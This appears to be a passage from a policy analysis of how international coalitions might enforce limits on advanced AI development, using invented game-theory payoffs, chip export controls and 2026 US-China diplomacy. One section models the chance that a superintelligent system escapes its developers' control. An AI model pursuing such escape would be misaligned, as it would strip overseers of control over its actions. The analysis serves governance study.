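The last difference matters most, because denying chips to an American project would require Taiwan, the Netherlands or South Korea to turn against a country that protects them. South Korea and Taiwan's dependence on American protection allowed the United States to stop their nuclear programmes in the 1970s and 1980s. Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have leverage but calls using it "economically suicidal". He thinks they might try it anyway if advanced AI went badly enough for them.

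### Who joins and who waits

An invented example shows why some states are harder to recruit than others. Suppose joining costs every state 4, mainly in lost trade, and a successful coalition is worth 10 to every state, member or not. A supplier is essential if the coalition fails without it.

| | Value of joining | Value of staying out | When it joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential supplier | 10 × chance that the others join, minus 4 | 0 | The chance is above 40% |
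| Non-essential state | 10 × chance that the coalition succeeds, minus 4 | 10 × chance that the coalition succeeds | A payment or penalty is worth more than 4 |

An essential supplier faces Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, in which it wants the coalition to succeed and holds back only if it doubts the others. A non-essential state benefits whether or not it joins, so persuading it that the danger is real does not make it join. MIRI proposes rewarding such states with access to the coalition's computers and help with monitoring costs, and penalising outsiders by refusing their AI services and denying them chips.

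Each additional essential supplier makes the problem harder. If a supplier needs four others to join and gives each a 75% chance of joining, the chance that all four join is about 32%, so the supplier stays out. It would join only if it gave each of the others at least about an 80% chance. The coalition can avoid this problem by making the agreement take effect only when every essential supplier has signed. Signing is then safe, because no supplier incurs the cost of 4 unless the coalition succeeds.

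The middle-power plan has a trigger of this kind, but it is based on output and population. A group of countries could pass both thresholds without the Netherlands or Taiwan and still be unable to cut off anyone's chip supply. Retaliation is a bigger obstacle. If an American threat raised what the Dutch would lose by joining from 4 to 9, they would need to be 90% sure that the others would join, and with a loss above 10 they would never join.

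One advantage of a coalition led by the United States and China, as in the MIRI draft, is that the states most able to punish others for joining would be members. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American halt would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else did. At first, then, the plan needs only the United States and China, but it can't start if either refuses, however many other countries have signed.

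Threatening reluctant partners only partly solves the problem of forming a coalition. In Wei's model, even a leading state that can impose secondary sanctions on countries that refuse to cooperate is still reluctant to work with countries whose goals differ from its own.

### What governments have done so far

The Security Council first met on the risks of AI in 2023. China said AI must not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against its use for censorship and repression, according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks as systems*. The Council met again in 2024 and held an open debate in September 2025, where speakers described AI as both beneficial and dangerous (United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*). In 2025 the General Assembly created an independent scientific panel, which could help governments reach a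 common view of the danger.

On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, addressed the Security Council. Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’* reports that he also asked for common testing standards, ways for states to verify each other's commitments, and a system for notifying one another of serious incidents.

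These proposals concern detection more than enforcement, and dpa-AFX reports that the Council's members disagreed about how to respond. Clément Delangue co-founded the AI company Hugging Face, which had used AI to defend itself against an attack by autonomous AI agents earlier in the year. He told the members that the biggest risk was instead the concentration of powerful AI in a few companies and countries, and he recommended openly shared models. Strict controls on chips and research could make that concentration worse.

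The day before the briefing, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Reuters quotes him as saying that the United States led China "by a lot" and that he meant to keep it that way. His government had thus publicly rejected international control over the country's leading AI firms, though it was also discussing a channel with China for reporting AI incidents. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, told the Council that the companies had chosen to race and that it should not accept their claim to be trapped, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

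When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published their draft in conference proceedings that July, they still acknowledged that the political will for it did not exist. In the meantime, they recommend preparatory steps such as tracking AI chips, setting up hotlines between American and Chinese officials and not building secret data centres. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons would be easier to agree on than any limit on training, because governments and companies would give up very little. For the same reason, agreement on the ban would be weak evidence that they would accept a limit that stopped their most valuable work.

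## Whether joint pressure would calm or corner an AI developer

If governments did agree on a limit for AI and then caught a project breaking it, the government behind the project would want to know, as Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi did, whether complying would end the pressure. This part of the nuclear record applies to AI because it depends on what governments expect of one another. The United States undermined its bargain with Iraq by also demanding Saddam's removal, and a coalition could undermine a bargain over data centres in the same way. Iran accepted lasting limits only when it could keep some enrichment, which suggests that an AI developer would accept a cap on its largest training runs more readily than a ban on all advanced work.

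Other lessons from the nuclear cases apply less well to AI because they depend on who already had the bomb and on how hard uranium is to hide.

### Enforcers with projects of their own

The five permanent members of the Security Council already had nuclear weapons when they began punishing other countries for seeking them, so they had to give up little themselves. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which would have to lead any strong coalition. Each can veto a resolution against itself, and both would have to give up work they still hope to profit from.

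An AI power would like its competitor to stop whether or not AI is dangerous, so its vote for a halt is little evidence of its motives. This weakens the hopeful view that joint pressure would calm a developer. If the United States demanded that China stop while American companies carried on, China could reasonably conclude that the United States wanted to win, and the signatures of thirty allies would hardly change that. The United States would be more believable if it stopped its own largest projects too, because a government bent on dominance would be reluctant to do so.

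The nuclear record is a better guide to a case in which the United States and China act together against a smaller country, much as the United States and the Soviet Union colluded over the NPT. That country would need foreign chips and would have no rival great power to turn to. It would be more isolated than North Korea has ever been, and its best hope would be that neither the United States nor China wanted the other to control it.

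If the project belongs to a company, the company's own government is probably the best enforcer. It can order the company to stop, search its offices and prosecute its managers, which is more control than the United States had over South Korea in the 1970s. That control supports the view that one strong state should do the enforcing, but only when that state wants the project stopped. If it does not, other states would have to persuade it to act.

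### A prize that looks decisive and close

In the earlier nuclear example, a dash for the weapon had a 30% chance of success and was worth −12 to the target, with success worth 100 and failure costing 60. If an AI developer puts its chance at 50%, the dash is worth

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = +20.

When a dash is worth −12 to the target, it dashes only if tight sanctions and a poor offer make its other options worse. At +20, it dashes even under no pressure, because doing nothing is worth 0, so easing the sanctions would not calm it. The coalition must either make complying worth more than 20 or reduce the chance that the dash succeeds. In this example, a dash is better than doing nothing whenever its chance of success is above 37.5%.

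An AI developer may also have more to gain than a nuclear proliferator. A first nuclear bomb helps a country deter attack, but superintelligence might let its owner defeat everyone else. Katzke and Futerman argue that it would do this only if it increased military power very suddenly. If progress were gradual, rivals could keep up or intervene in time. Nobody knows which is more likely, but believing in a sudden increase is enough to tempt a leader. President Trump, whose administration calls AI "super intelligence" or SI, told reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

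Enforcers who believe the finished system would give its owner a decisive advantage also have a reason to attack before it is complete. Katzke and Futerman add that a rival might think it could keep a limited attack, such as a cyberattack, from escalating to nuclear war. A developer that expects such an attack has a reason to hurry, and hurrying gives its rival more reason to attack.

### Copies that inspectors cannot count

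When Iran complied in 2015, it shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia, and inspectors could weigh what was left. A trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy and send abroad, so a government that deleted a forbidden model could not prove it had kept no copy. After Iraq secretly destroyed weapons in 1991, it likewise could not prove that it had kept none.

A coalition would therefore have to concentrate on chips, which are harder to hide. But a developer can rent chips in another country. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips after the United States restricted their sale to China, and that data centres in the region rented computing power to Chinese companies.

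The American government has changed its position on whether this was legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In November 2026, BIS said that supplying Chinese companies in this way had been illegal since 2023. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls some of the agency's claims about past arrangements "contestable".

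If one government can change its mind about what its own rule forbids, a coalition of dozens will struggle to agree on what counts as dangerous AI. The uncertainty also raises q, the chance of punishment after complying, because a government could be punished next year for something lawful today. The target government therefore gains less by complying. The emergency changes to the training limit in the MIRI draft would have this drawback.

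### The danger to the developer itself

Unlike a nuclear weapon, a superintelligent system could have aims of its own and might escape its makers' control. Katzke and Futerman argue that control would be hardest to keep if AI improved fast enough to give a decisive advantage, though they don't estimate how likely a loss of control is.

To add this danger to the example, suppose that losing control would cost the developer 200. Let r be the chance that it loses control of a system it has succeeded in building. The dash is then worth

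0.5 × (100 × (1 − r) − 200 × r) − 0.5 × 60 = 20 − 150r.

| Leader's estimate of r | Value of the dash |
|---|---|
| 0% | +20 |
| 5% | +12.5 |
| 10% | +5 |
| 20% | −10 |
| 30% | −25 |

A leader who puts the risk at 20% would accept even the modest way out from the nuclear example, in which the target lost 8. Proliferators had no comparable reason to welcome limits on themselves. The risk gives the leader a reason to accept a joint halt but not to stop alone, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

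The people who would have to agree see the risk very differently. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The same month, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and needed watching.

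### Making compliance worth more than the dash

A government that stops its AI project has to worry that the enforcers will continue theirs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the target would lose 100 by falling behind a rival with superintelligence. Complying is then worth whatever benefits the coalition shares, minus 100 times the chance that one of the enforcers builds the system anyway.

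| What the coalition offers | Shared benefits | Chance an enforcer builds it | Value of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the enforcers continue | 0 | 50% | −50 |
| Shared benefits, while the enforcers continue | 30 | 50% | −20 |
| Shared benefits and a promise to stop | 30 | 20% | +10 |
| Shared benefits and a halt that the target can inspect | 30 | 5% | +25 |

Only the last offer is worth more than a dash, which is valued at +20. The benefits might be access to approved AI systems, computing power or medical discoveries made with those systems. They help, but the coalition can withdraw most of them, as the United States did with Iran's oil waivers.

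Verification of the enforcers' own projects adds the final 15 points. This would be a large change from the nuclear cases, since the P5+1 never offered to let Iranian inspectors into its members' weapons plants. A superpower would resist opening its most valuable laboratories to the country it was pressing. But if it refuses, the target has only the superpower's word that the superpower's own work has stopped.

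A joint halt also makes cheating more attractive, because a secret project has fewer competitors and more time when everyone else has stopped. Inspectors would have to watch the target closely enough to offset this. If they reduced the secret project's chance of success from 50% to 30%, the dash would be worth −12 again and a much smaller offer would be enough.

### Leaders who doubt the danger or welcome the risk

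Katzke and Futerman assume that governments care above all about their own survival. A leader who thinks loss of control is science fiction may share that goal and still see no reason to halt. For him, r is zero and the dash is worth the full +20. Warnings will not persuade him, but the offers in the second table might, because he can want a share of the benefits and fear a rival's project without believing that AI is dangerous.

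Offers have much less effect on a leader who wants dominance and will gamble to get it. If he values success at 300 instead of 100, the dash is worth 0.5 × 300 − 0.5 × 60 = +120, and every offer in the table is worth far less. He may even welcome the domestic power that Katzke and Futerman count among the dangers of superintelligence.

The coalition would have to cut such a leader's chance of success to below about 24% to make the best offer attractive to him. It could try to do this by withholding chips, hiring away engineers or sabotaging data centres. As in the nuclear example, it would have to act quickly, or the leader would start at once. The people around him might also be easier to persuade, and a project that depends on a few hundred critical researchers can't make much progress if enough of them leave out of fear.

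### American chip controls and Beijing's reply

American chip controls on China are the closest thing to outside pressure on a leading AI developer. However, no coalition has yet pressed such a developer to stop, and China has not broken any limit that other states agreed on.

On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips. It requires a licence for chips going into any data centre in the world that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Russia, Iran or 19 other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too. The Commerce Department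 has said it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Enforcement of this kind is unilateral even if those countries comply.

BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions on technology that could threaten American security. The United States also wants to keep its lead over China in AI (The Korea Times, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, whose department helped write the rule, argues that this lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He says the United States wants to "de-risk" its trade with China without cutting it off (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

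The announcement sets out nothing China could do to have the chip controls lifted. A government that only wants to slow a rival's military technology doesn't need such a condition. But without one, the controls give Beijing no reason to limit its own AI projects, since it could halt all of them and still have no promise of chips.

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked to settle the dispute through consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry's quoted remarks mention encirclement, the accusation Japan made in 1941.

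Chen Hong, a Chinese academic, described American policy as "technological containment" in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, but he attributed the chip rule to domestic political pressure and a power struggle between American departments. A government that believes this explanation has less to fear than one that sees a settled American plan to cripple it.

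Fears of encirclement may grow if more countries join the pressure. According to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, Trump met the leaders of India, Australia and Japan on 17 November and wants to cooperate more closely with them on AI. American senators are also considering ways to align allies' chip restrictions with those of the US.

### Why China is not in Japan's position

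China took a mild first practical step after the rule. On 24 November it extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which needs them for chips and military equipment. One Chinese researcher called this "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). According to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), China still bans sales to American military users, and the extension lasts only until 27 January. China can therefore resume the wider ban at short notice.

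The threat is serious. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, and its mineral controls helped force Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Japan had nothing comparable to withhold in 1941. A target that can retaliate has an option besides waiting, complying and dashing, so it is less likely to feel cornered.

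China may also benefit from waiting. Japan's oil ran down month by month after the embargo, but chips keep working for years, and China is learning to make its own. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced that Washington lets them buy, because China is building its own supply. He thinks China is probably many years behind, although he has an interest in saying that his policy works. If China's chips are improving, waiting becomes more attractive each year. That would change if Beijing came to believe that an American company was about to build superintelligence, because China's own chip industry could not catch up in time.

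The pressure might also ease on its own. Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of chip controls, resigned as head of Nvidia that November over his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. Trump helped get him reinstated on 23 November, a week after the Trump administration tightened the controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in the Straits Times article *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, thinks Beijing sees these divisions in Washington as a reason to protect its relationship with Trump.

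### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have been talking about AI even as they dispute chips. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both scheduled the next exchange for November, according to the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that they did not make clear which incidents would count. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

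Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect. Global Times (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

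Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate regulation. He also said he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", and a halt to the most advanced training might well do that. Zhu Feng, a professor at Nanjing University, said the summit would not change Washington's decision to compete with China.

Talks and an alert channel fall short of an enforcement coalition, because neither government has accepted a limit on its own developers, opened their data centres to the other or promised to act against anyone else's project. The channel could still prevent a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Regular meetings may make later cooperation easier, as Walentek's model of joint sanctions implies.

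China's willingness to keep talking suggests that American pressure has not made it desperate. We can't infer from this how China would react if its remaining partners joined the pressure, or if the demand were to stop its most advanced work. The talks are also fragile. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China, which replied by calling for dialogue and reserving the right to retaliate. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before their trade truce expires on 10 January.
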